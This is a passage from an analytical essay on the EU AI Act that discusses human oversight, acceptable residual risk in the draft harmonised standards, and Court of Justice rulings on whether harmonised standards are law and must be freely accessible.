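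The conflict is less severe if people review cases on request. Suppose 95 of the 1,000 applicants contest their result and 25 of them are right to do so. The same overseer would correct 15 errors and add 7, so total errors would fall from 50 to 42. However, applicants who do not suspect a mistake will not complain, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system throughout its use. Review on request could therefore supplement routine oversight of high-risk systems but could hardly replace it.

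### What the draft standard covers

The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public enquiry in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The British standards body's entry for the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as applying to all sectors and intended mainly for providers, the organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft can therefore do little about an employer that gives its recruiters too many CVs to review, except through the provider's instructions. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expects those instructions to state the competence that overseers need, according to its outline *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

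DIN's published contents list shows that the draft is closely tied to risk management. The draft has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, how quickly someone must react, overload, and cases where no human could intervene in real time. It distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review might suit recruitment software, because a recruiter can usually reverse a rejection the next day, whereas the overseer of a fast-moving machine has no later chance to correct a mistake.

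Other clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. Engineers can verify these much as they verify the brakes on a machine. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and keeping reviewers independent of each other. These measures go further than a checklist item signed by two people, since the second reviewer might simply copy the first.

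The most important clause for effectiveness may be a short one, separate from the clause on awareness, that requires testing for automation bias. Such a test would fit the European Commission's description of the standards it requested as "performance-based". But without a pass mark, a provider could find that its overseers accept 90% of biased recommendations, record the result and still comply. The test also needs to count how often overseers wrongly override correct outputs. If it measured only how often they accept wrong ones, an overseer who corrects 30 errors but introduces 95 new ones might pass.

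Until the standard is ready, providers have to rely on guidance such as the stopgap guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission says that it also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

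The draft standard's section on measures that the deployer carries out also has a clause on limits to residual risk. A provider who leaves the checking to an employer's staff therefore has to estimate how many errors those staff will miss or add, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to sell the product.

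## Acceptable risk as a measurable clause

Article 9 requires residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider must make that judgement for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate and inform deployers about the rest. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has defined in advance, as the Act does not supply any numbers.

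The duty covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore includes a question about whether providers foresee risks they cannot reasonably reduce. On a literal reading, Article 9 would exclude such risks. That would be odd, since a serious risk that nobody can reduce is a good reason not to sell the product.

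### Judged by whom, for whom and against what

The legislature has made some of these judgments by banning a few uses of AI and allowing others under conditions. But its criteria are often abstract, so the Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risk to the provider or deployer, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Under Article 9 the provider judges first, but a market surveillance authority can disagree later, and Article 82 lets it demand corrective measures even for a system that complies with the Act. A public agency must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system, but by then the provider has normally settled the design.

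Article 9 does not specify whose risk counts, either. In an invented example, 10,000 people are entitled to a welfare benefit, and 1,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority. An agency can buy one of two software designs. Design A wrongly refuses 100 people, spread evenly across the population, so 10 of them belong to the minority. Design B wrongly refuses 60, but 50 of them belong to the minority.

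| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 60 |
| Among the 9,000 majority claimants | 90 | 10 |
| Among the 1,000 minority claimants | 10 | 50 |
| Risk to a majority claimant | 1% | 0.11% |
| Risk to a minority claimant | 1% | 5% |

A limit of 80 wrongful refusals in total would allow only design B, while a limit of 2% for every group would allow only design A. An auditor could check either limit, so measurement is not the difficulty.

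Weighting the refusals does not settle the choice between A and B, because people disagree about the weights. If refusing a minority claimant is *m* times as bad as refusing a majority claimant, A's errors are as bad as 90 + 10*m* and B's as bad as 10 + 50*m*, so A is better when *m* is greater than 2. Someone who considers every refusal equally bad will choose B, while someone who thinks it much worse to concentrate errors on people who already face prejudice will choose A. Others would not add up the errors at all, because they think a state should not spare the majority at a minority's expense, whatever the total.

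Discrimination law might rule out design B, since the agency would have to show that such a large gap was proportionate. But if a third design left 70 wrongful refusals, 20 of them in the minority, the minority's risk would be 2%, twice its risk under A, with 30 fewer wrongful refusals overall than under A. The law sets no figure for deciding whether that is acceptable.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If human caseworkers used to refuse 150 entitled people, at the same rate in every group, both A and B would reduce the total, but B would raise wrongful refusals in the minority from 15 to 50. A provider that compared only totals with past practice could describe B as the safest option available.

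### How other fields decide

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The draft AI standard on risk management, prEN 18228, uses the same definition and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, according to its public sample, *AI Risk Management*. The definition works well enough for toys, because nearly everyone wants to prevent choking, but it gives a provider no way to find out what society values when people disagree, as they would about the two benefit designs.

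Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. The draft AI standard contains almost the same sentence. The approach suits devices better than benefits software, because the patient who bears a device's risk usually also receives its benefit, while benefits software saves the agency money and the claimant is harmed by its errors.

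Even for devices, the approach led to a dispute over cost, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes in detail. EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". ISO 14971 had treated this as roughly equivalent to the British phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later clarification ruled out economic considerations.

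The organisations that certify devices then reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers evidently went on weighing costs, but outsiders could no longer see how. Current device law is more workable because manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a surgeon's electric cutting tool would be safer at very low power but would no longer cut.

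Britain applies ALARP to workplace safety and combines it with numerical limits. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. Under that judgment, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, set out the limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

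| Annual risk of death | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Suppose 50 workers each face a 1 in 2,000 risk of dying at work each year, and a new guard would halve it. The guard would prevent 50 × 1/4,000 = 0.0125 deaths a year, or a quarter of a death over 20 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £500,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the employer reject a guard that costs £600,000. Under ALARP the employer must install it, because its cost does not grossly exceed its benefit.

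The Commission objected to the British test here too, arguing in court that it fell short of EU workplace safety law. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 (C-127/05) because the Commission had not proved its claim.

### What makes the British limits possible

HSE could set these limits because it was counting deaths, had good records of them and was a public authority. Those setting similar limits for fundamental rights mostly lack all three advantages.

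A death in a mine and a death in a chemical plant are similar enough to compare and add up. Even so, HSE had to decide that the public deserves a stricter limit than workers, who are paid and have some control over the danger. Rights are much harder to add up. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines human dignity, privacy, equal treatment and the common good, and finds that each has several competing interpretations. A regulator must choose an interpretation before it can measure anything, and must choose again when it combines different risks into one figure. Article 9 requires the provider to combine them in order to judge the overall residual risk, although no common measure exists for harms such as a wrongful refusal and a leaked medical record.

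Probability is also difficult to apply because the draft standard defines harm to include any interference with a fundamental right, even one that leaves the person no worse off. Software that reads every claimant's bank statements interferes with privacy every time, so the probability of harm is 100%. The agency can't lower that probability while it keeps reading every claimant's statements. It is more useful to ask whether the agency has a good enough reason to read them, as courts do for most rights.

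Frequency is also harder to establish. British employers must report deaths at work, and few go unnoticed. An agency often learns of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals. Suppose 30% of wrongly refused majority claimants appeal, but only 10% of minority claimants do, perhaps because of language barriers. Design A would then produce 28 appeals and design B only 8. B would appear to make less than a third as many errors as A, when it actually makes 60% as many. The appeals would also hide most of the disparity in B's errors, because B would wrongly refuse 10 majority claimants and 50 minority claimants, but only three and five of them would appeal.

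The British limits grew out of a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1987 the inquiry's report recommended that HSE publish its view of tolerable risk. HSE did so the next year, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. Critics knew which figure to dispute and which body to complain to. Under the AI Act, a company can choose its own figure and record it in technical documentation that the public does not normally see.

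A narrower clause could meet all three conditions. A ministry could define the harm for one benefit in one country as refusing a person who is entitled to payment. It could ask experienced caseworkers to recheck a random sample of refusals instead of relying on appeals. It could then set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for all claimants and another for each group, and defend both in parliament. A standard for all high-risk AI systems cannot do this. Its writers also have no precedent among EU product standards for integrating fundamental rights, according to a Joint Research Centre analysis cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

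### Is a reasonable judgment enough?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote while the Commission, Council and Parliament were negotiating the Act. The Commission's proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". That phrase had caused trouble for medical devices, and the proposal left out the exception for the balance of benefit and risk. Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version. Providers can always add one more precaution, so they have to stop somewhere, and a provider that must act reasonably has to explain why it stopped there.

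They take their account of reasonableness from negligence law. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much less useful it would make the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone wants one. Under this test, selling a product is unreasonable if the risk is still too high for the benefits after every feasible precaution.

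One objection is that companies would resolve doubts in whatever way kept their own costs down. Judges find it hard to balance safety against cost even after an accident, with both sides in court, whereas a provider would do it before the sale with no claimant present. Fraser and Bello y Villarino agree that this is a serious objection. They would give safety more weight than cost, perhaps through ALARP, and would involve regulators and affected people in setting the criteria.

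They also reply that stricter wording does not remove the value judgment. If the law requires providers to reduce risk as far as possible, providers will look to the "state of the art", which in practice means what leading companies do. In 2023, competition from OpenAI led Google to announce that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, and a benchmark based on industry practice would have changed accordingly.

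This reply succeeds against the Commission's wording, but it does not make the provider a suitable judge. Reasonableness can help decide whether an agency should pay €200,000 for software that makes 20 fewer errors in every group, but it cannot settle the choice between designs A and B, because adding up costs and benefits ignores how they are distributed. A court could count equality among the interests at stake, but it would then need some other reason for the weight it gave to equality.

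The final Act combines Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" with the Council's limit to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. It dropped the word "reasonably" from the judgment of acceptability. Parliament had also wanted the article itself to mention experts and external stakeholders, but they appear only in a recital, which explains the Act without creating a duty.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* nevertheless connects the final wording with ALARP. Article 9 supports this reading by calling for an "appropriate balance" when providers implement their risk measures. But a precaution can be technically feasible and ruinously expensive, so the text does not clearly allow a provider to refuse one because of cost. If the standard does not settle whether they can, providers may go back to keeping a second document.

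### Acceptable to experts, trusted by the public

The EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that it equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that this is too simple an idea of trust. Their review of research on AI in the public sector found that trust depends on many other things. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), these include the legitimacy of government institutions and trust in the people who design and use the system. Laux et al. also object that the Act leaves risk assessment to developers and experts, and they recommend more public participation.

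In the benefits example, an expert panel might find design B acceptable because it makes the fewest errors. Minority claimants who learned that they faced 45 times the majority's risk would have good reason not to trust the agency. The panel's calculation would be correct but would not address their complaint.

A defender of the Act can reply that a law needs a test that inspectors can apply to a product, and that trust is a poor test. People sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it, as the experiments with biased hiring advice showed. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned in an earlier version of the paper that actual trust may not match how trustworthy a system is. On this view, the Act does enough if it makes systems safer, and people will decide for themselves whether to trust them. This is a fair defence of the legal test, but not of advertising the systems that pass it as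 trustworthy AI.

A provider can learn from consultation what a wrongful refusal does to a family and whether people know how to appeal. But consultation does not protect a minority unless somebody has decided beforehand that certain outcomes are unacceptable, however many people favour them. If all 10,000 claimants voted out of self-interest, design B would win by 9,000 to 1,000.

### Experts assess the risk, politicians set the level

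EU courts have discussed this division of labour in a case about animal feed. Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to feed to make animals grow faster. Some governments feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the evidence did not justify a ban, but the Council banned this use in 1998. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban.

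In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002), the Court of First Instance held that scientific experts estimate how likely an adverse effect is and how serious it would be, while the political institutions determine what level of risk is unacceptable for society. The Court explained that experts have scientific legitimacy but "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". In its 2000 communication on precaution, the Commission likewise called judging the acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility" (quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino).

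Under *Pfizer*, the institutions cannot demand zero risk or act on a purely hypothetical danger. If they depart from the experts' opinion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight. This arrangement would also be sensible for the benefits software. Statisticians would estimate that one design leaves 100 wrongful refusals and the other 60, and report who suffers them. An elected or politically accountable body would then choose between the designs.

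*Pfizer* does not show that Article 9 is unlawful, though. The Council had chosen the level of acceptable risk itself, and the dispute was whether it could overrule its scientists. Nobody asked the Court whether a legislature may leave that choice to a manufacturer. One could also argue that Parliament and the Council exercised their political responsibility when they adopted the word "acceptable". But a standards committee that set the level would be in a weaker position than the feed scientists, who at least advised a public authority that made the decision.

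### A different idea of risk

Even the word "risk" has more than one technical meaning. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Standards of this type help an organisation achieve its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

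Suppose one in 200 wrongly rejected job applicants sues the provider of the recruitment software, and each lawsuit costs the provider €20,000. A wrongful rejection then costs the provider €100 on average. Managers who looked only at the provider's objectives could reasonably ignore the problem. Under the Act's definition, the 199 applicants who never sue count as much as the one who does.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 on quality management and found it unsuitable. It told the Ombudsman that the two management systems had "foundational differences" in their concept of risk and overall objective. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess an AI system's potential consequences for individuals and society, but they can still weigh the results against their own objectives. EN 18286 took its place for Article 17. CEN and CENELEC still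 put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry for adoption as a European standard, although ETUC explains that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act.

The Commission's decision kept a company's commercial risks from being confused with risks to the public. It did not settle how much risk to the public is acceptable, which is the subject of the risk management standard.

### What the draft standard leaves to providers

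The draft, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. The enquiry in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft's catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, a month after the Commission's request expires.

The draft avoids the mistake that disqualified ISO/IEC 42001. It uses the Act's definition of risk, and its scope excludes risks that organisations face. It also takes some care in putting rights into engineering terms, distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Its definition of a vulnerable group can include people whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions, so the benefit claimants would probably qualify.

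The draft makes management responsible for the provider's policy on acceptable levels of risk. It has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The criteria must be "objective", but two objective criteria can lead to opposite choices, as "no more than 80 wrongful refusals" and "no more than 2% in any group" do in the benefits example.

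The provider also has to decide how severe each harm is, since the draft's definition of severity does not require a numerical measure. The draft describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider defines its criteria, so they may influence the outcome. But their perception of whether their rights have been interfered with is not decisive. This is legally defensible, because people can be unaware of covert surveillance or mistaken about their rights, but it leaves the provider to judge between their view and its own.

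One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights and how the protection of rights varies. Another covers objective evidence for those criteria. Both are "informative", which in a standard means they offer guidance but set no requirements, so a provider could ignore them and still claim to follow the standard.

This restraint is sensible because a 2% limit for every high-risk system would be wrong for most of them. Requiring a provider to write down its limit before testing also makes it harder to adjust the limit to match the results. An inspector who sees a limit of 80 wrongful refusals can ask why there is no separate limit for each group.

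How far the inspector can pursue that question depends on whether the standard's Annex Z lists the acceptability of the residual risk as a covered requirement, or only the process for judging that acceptability.

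## Are harmonised standards law?

Annex Z determines what a market surveillance authority has to presume about a product, yet a private committee writes it and no parliament votes on it. Standards bodies describe harmonised standards as voluntary, but if they are law, people should be able to read them without paying, courts should be able to interpret them, and whoever made them must have had the power to do so. The Court of Justice has addressed parts of this problem in five judgments since 2012.

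### A private gatekeeper

The earliest of them, *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), concerned a private standard rather than a harmonised one. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings that join water or gas pipes. DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry, certified such fittings against its own standard. It added a 3,000-hour test to that standard and withdrew Fra.bo's certificate when the company did not submit a result. Fra.bo could in theory sell its fittings without the certificate, but German law presumed that certified fittings met the required technical rules, and almost all German customers bought only certified ones.

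The EU's rules on the free movement of goods normally bind states, so the German court asked whether they also bound DVGW. The Court of Justice held that they did, because DVGW in practice controlled access to the German market.

In *Fra.bo*, the Court applied free-movement rules to a national body, and no harmonised standard covered Fra.bo's fittings. Yet lawyers often cite the case as a ruling on harmonised standards. For example, Kanevskaia (2025) writes in *Is it really all about the money?* that the Court found harmonised standards mandatory in practice, since the presumption of conformity is too strong for companies to show compliance by other means. The case does show that the Court considers how much power a private standard has in the market, even if companies are formally free to ignore it.

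### The cracked floors in Ballymun

The Court dealt with a real harmonised standard in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), C-613/14. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin, using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. The Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests showed that rock taken from the building did not meet the Irish version of the European standard EN 13242, particularly on sulphur, and the High Court found Irish Asphalt in breach of contract.

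On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law". It reasoned that the standard determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. CEN wrote EN 13242, but at the Commission's request, under its supervision and within the limits of the essential requirements in the directive on construction products. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but the Court thought this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

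One of those effects is that member states may not impose additional requirements for market entry on products that meet the standard. The Court had already ruled against Germany in 2014 for imposing such requirements.

The Supreme Court also asked whether Irish judges had to presume that rock meeting the standard was of merchantable quality, and whether the builder had to use the tests named in the standard to prove a breach. The Court of Justice answered no to both. The directive regulated market access and did not harmonise contract law, so the presumption did not bind a court deciding a contract dispute. The builder could rely on tests carried out after the floors had cracked.

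An employer could probably use the same reasoning against the provider of its recruitment software. If the software ranked applicants badly, the provider could not defeat a contract claim just by showing that it had followed a cited standard. The Court relied on the directive's narrow aim of removing trade barriers. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so the comparison is not exact, but this wider aim is hardly a reason to give buyers less protection.

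*James Elliott* established only that the Court of Justice can interpret harmonised standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expected this to bring judges and technical standardisation much closer together. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, went further and expected the Court to review more actively whether standards are lawful. Even the power to interpret matters for AI, because committees may include open norms in their standards. If a cited standard requires an "appropriate" test dataset, the Court, not the engineers who chose the word, ultimately decides what it means.

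### Paying to read the law

People have to buy harmonised standards, which is odd if the standards are part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which lets people request documents that EU institutions hold. An institution may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused, and the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the refusal.

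In June 2023, Advocate General Medina advised the Court of Justice on the appeal (C-588/21 P). According to IEU Monitoring, she argued that a harmonised standard has the same effect as a mandatory rule for anyone who wants to contest the presumption of conformity. She also wanted harmonised standards published in full in the Official Journal and proposed excluding them from copyright protection in general.

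The Court annulled the Commission's refusal on 5 March 2024, but on narrower grounds. It held that the four standards formed part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Companies could in theory demonstrate compliance by other means, but this could be difficult or even impossible. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, and it did not order the Commission to publish them.

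Both sides welcomed parts of the judgment. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". In a statement that appears in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question*, CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Court had not followed the Advocate General on copyright. Alexandru Soroiu argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) that the judgment requires harmonised standards to be published even if nobody requests them, and that it also casts doubt on their copyright protection.

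Soroiu's argument has some force, since people do not normally have to write to an institution to find out what the law is. But the Court was deciding a dispute about a request, and it could have adopted Medina's broader proposals but did not. Copyright also still matters in practice after disclosure. A trade union, for example, might be able to read a standard on bias for free but still need a licence to republish its clauses or turn them into a checking tool for its members.

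### The cigarette that passes the test

The most revealing dispute is about how cigarette emissions are measured. Directive 2014/40 limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them using ISO standards. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air, which dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover many of these holes with their fingers and lips, but the ISO method leaves them open.

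RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, repeated the measurements with a method closer to how people smoke. It found emissions about three times as high on average, according to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court* (2025). TabakNee is the news site of the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, the Dutch campaign group that brought the case. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that RIVM's results for tar were up to 26 times the official figure.

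In an invented example, brand A emits 9 mg of tar in the ISO test and 18 mg when smoked. Brand B, which has more holes in its filter, emits 4 mg in the test and 24 mg when smoked. Both comply with the 10 mg limit, and a smoker who switched to B for its lower figure would inhale more tar. Lowering the limit to 5 mg would not solve the problem, because it would ban A and leave B on sale. The legislature chose the limit, but the measurement method determines which cigarettes the limit bans and how much tar smokers inhale.

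In 2018 the foundation and 14 other applicants asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them, and to have any cigarettes that exceeded them withdrawn. The authority refused, so the applicants went to the Rotterdam District Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court upheld the directive in February 2022 (C-160/20). Its press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022) explains that the legislature has broad discretion in political, economic and social choices, and may refer to ISO standards if the reference is clear, precise and predictable. The tobacco industry had helped ISO write these standards, but this alone did not invalidate the reference. The Court declined to assess the directive's validity against the newer studies in the case because they appeared after the directive was adopted in April 2014.

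The foundation still gained something, because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal and the public could not find out how laboratories measured emissions. The Court held that the standards bound manufacturers, which could get them from national standards bodies, but did not bind the public generally. If they did not bind the foundation, the national court would have to look for another method. That method had to be suitable for measuring what a cigarette emits when smoked as intended, and reflect a high level of health protection, especially for young people.

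The Rotterdam court then ruled for the foundation. It held that the ISO method could not be enforced against the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive, because it did not adequately account for blocked filters. The authority, the Dutch government and several tobacco companies appealed. The appeals tribunal for trade and industry referred the case to the Court of Justice a second time (C-155/24).

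Advocate General Emiliou found the 2022 judgment ambiguous. Read broadly, it would let a national court use another method whenever someone like the foundation lacked access to the ISO standards. He preferred a narrower reading, which would allow this only if the manufacturers lacked access. TabakNee reports that he also raised the more radical possibility that the directive's provision on measurement was invalid because the standards had not appeared in the Official Journal. He wanted the Court to reopen the hearing on that point.

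### Why the foundation lost

The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's more important cases, ruled against the foundation on 21 April 2026. According to the press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court accepted that the foundation must be able to check whether cigarettes comply with the limits, but only by the ISO methods the directive prescribes. Because all the parties had consulted the official text of the standards and could rely on it in court, the foundation could not use the lack of publication to obtain a different method.

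This partly follows from the 2022 judgment. The Court had exempted the public because people could not find out what the method was, and that reason no longer applied to a group that had read it. But the foundation's complaint had always been that the method was wrong. The lack of publication gave it an indirect way to raise that complaint, and it lost that route by reading the standards. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) suggests that people who have not seen the standards might have more success. That would give campaigners a reason not to read the text they want to challenge, although courts would probably stop accepting the argument that they had not read it once everyone had free access.

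Under the two judgments, the foundation could not use RIVM's findings to show that the directive was invalid, because they came too late, or to measure compliance, because the directive prescribes ISO methods. The National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, notes in its commentary *Cigarette emissions* (2026) that the Commission has the power to adapt the methods to scientific progress. According to TabakNee, the Court's vice-president said at the hearing that it would be "scandalous" if judges had to resolve the contradiction. The case has gone back to the Dutch tribunal for a final decision.

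The AI Act has no equivalent of tobacco law's 10 mg limit, which the public can at least argue about, so a committee that specifies how to measure errors has even more influence than ISO had. Suppose an accuracy standard lets providers test recruitment software on typed CVs, while many real applicants upload photographs of theirs. The software could have a declared error rate of 3% and a much higher one in use without exceeding any error limit in the Act.

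### What free access requires

The foundation did win on access. The operative part of *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) requires the ISO standards to be freely accessible under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". It does not define these words, but their ordinary meaning is quite demanding. General access should be open to anyone with an interest in the rules, not only companies or people already in court. Access is effective if people can get the official text without great effort and in time to use it. Non-discriminatory access should give a campaign group the same terms as a manufacturer. TabakNee says people can consult the ISO methods in one standards body's library, which would hardly be enough.

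The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) reports that when someone like the foundation requests such a standard under Regulation 1049/2001, the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property rights. It also reports that the EU must bear the cost of providing access, since it chose to impose obligations by reference to these texts. The Court treated access as separate from enforceability, which concerns whether a standard binds the companies subject to it.

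In a statement, CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment as "confirming the current approach" to access. They noted that the Court had again said nothing on whether copyright exists, and concluded that copyright protection remains untouched. They are right that the Court did not abolish copyright, but it clearly limited what a copyright holder can prevent. They also applied the judgment to harmonised standards, although it concerned ISO standards that a directive makes compulsory. This seems reasonable after the 2024 ruling, and the standards bodies themselves now speak of harmonised standards "that form part of EU law".

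It is less clear that the current approach meets the Court's four conditions. Zhou, Tissing and van den Oetelaar (2025), in *Copyright and Standards*, examined access in the Netherlands after the 2024 judgment. They wrote their student report with Public.Resource.Org, which had won that case. They estimate that there are about 5,000 harmonised standards. The Dutch standards body listed about 150 free ones on a web page and offered a few hundred in total on its portal, mostly in a read-only format. Most of the standards the students looked for were behind a paywall, and several were missing from the portal.

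On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release some standards owned by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in response to access requests. In December the two bodies asked the General Court to annul that decision (T-631/24). According to the notice *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), they argue that the judgment of March 2024 covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission should have consulted them and paid fair compensation. They also rely on World Trade Organization agreements and object to the Commission releasing their texts worldwide, including to people not subject to EU law. The case was still undecided when Zhou and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

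The cigarette judgment weakens the first of these arguments because it requires free access to ISO standards, at least where EU law makes them compulsory. But it may strengthen the claim for compensation, since the EU has to bear the cost of access.

The outcome could affect AI standards because standards often refer to one another. In *James Elliott*, EN 13242 required a sulphur test set out in a second standard, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission. A cited AI standard on logging could similarly refer to ISO/IEC 24970 for the record format. Someone with free access to the first standard might then have to buy the second to learn what the first requires.

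### Two readings of "part of EU law"

These cases can be read to mean that citation turns a harmonised standard into law in the full sense. The EU would then have to publish the whole text, courts could strike it down, and private ownership of the copyright would be hard to justify. The phrase "part of EU law" could also have a limited, technical meaning. The commissioned *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* argues that the Court used it in *James Elliott* only to establish its jurisdiction to give preliminary rulings, which answer questions from national courts. DIN's *ECJ strengthens the proven division of labour* similarly says the phrase should be "understood with restrictions", because private organisations write the standards and companies use them voluntarily.

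*James Elliott* gives the limited reading some support. The Court noted that it can interpret measures with no binding effect, so a text can be part of EU law without being binding. But "solely" is too strong. The Court based its jurisdiction on the standard's legal effects, including the right of compliant products to enter every national market. In 2024 it relied on harmonised standards' status as part of EU law to justify public access to them, which has nothing to do with preliminary rulings. A limited reading fits these cases only if it covers access as well as interpretation.

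The full reading has a different weakness, which is that none of these judgments obliges a company to follow a harmonised standard that the legislation leaves voluntary. The ISO methods bound tobacco companies because the directive prescribed them, whereas Article 40 of the AI Act only gives systems that follow cited standards a presumption of conformity. An authority that suspected the recruitment software of failing on photographed CVs could therefore run its own test with photographs and use the results to rebut the presumption, while the Dutch foundation could use only ISO's methods.

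Harmonised standards are voluntary mainly for the companies that use them. Medina was right that an authority has to overcome the presumption of conformity even if it disagrees with the standard. If the reasoning in *James Elliott* applies to the AI Act, a member state that finds a cited bias standard too lenient would also struggle to require an extra test before sale.

The limited reading fits the judgments better once it is extended to cover access to standards, because the Court has added legal consequences one at a time and has not treated standards as ordinary legislation. The table shows what each reading would mean for an AI standard.

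| | Before citation | After citation, limited reading | After citation, full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's position | May use it, but gains no presumption | May use it and gains the presumption | The same, but courts treat it as close to compulsory |
| Interpretation by the Court of Justice | Probably unavailable | Available | Available |
| Ruling on the standard's own validity | Unavailable | Uncertain | Available |
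| Public access | No right based on its legal effects | Free access, at least on request | Full text in the Official Journal |
| Copyright | Intact | Exists, but cannot prevent access | Doubtful |

The date of citation therefore matters on either reading. In *James Elliott* the Court made the standard's legal effects depend on the Commission publishing its reference. Until the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, a small company had to buy it like any other private publication. The company can now ask the Commission for a free copy on the grounds that succeeded in 2024, and an Irish or Dutch court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret a clause.

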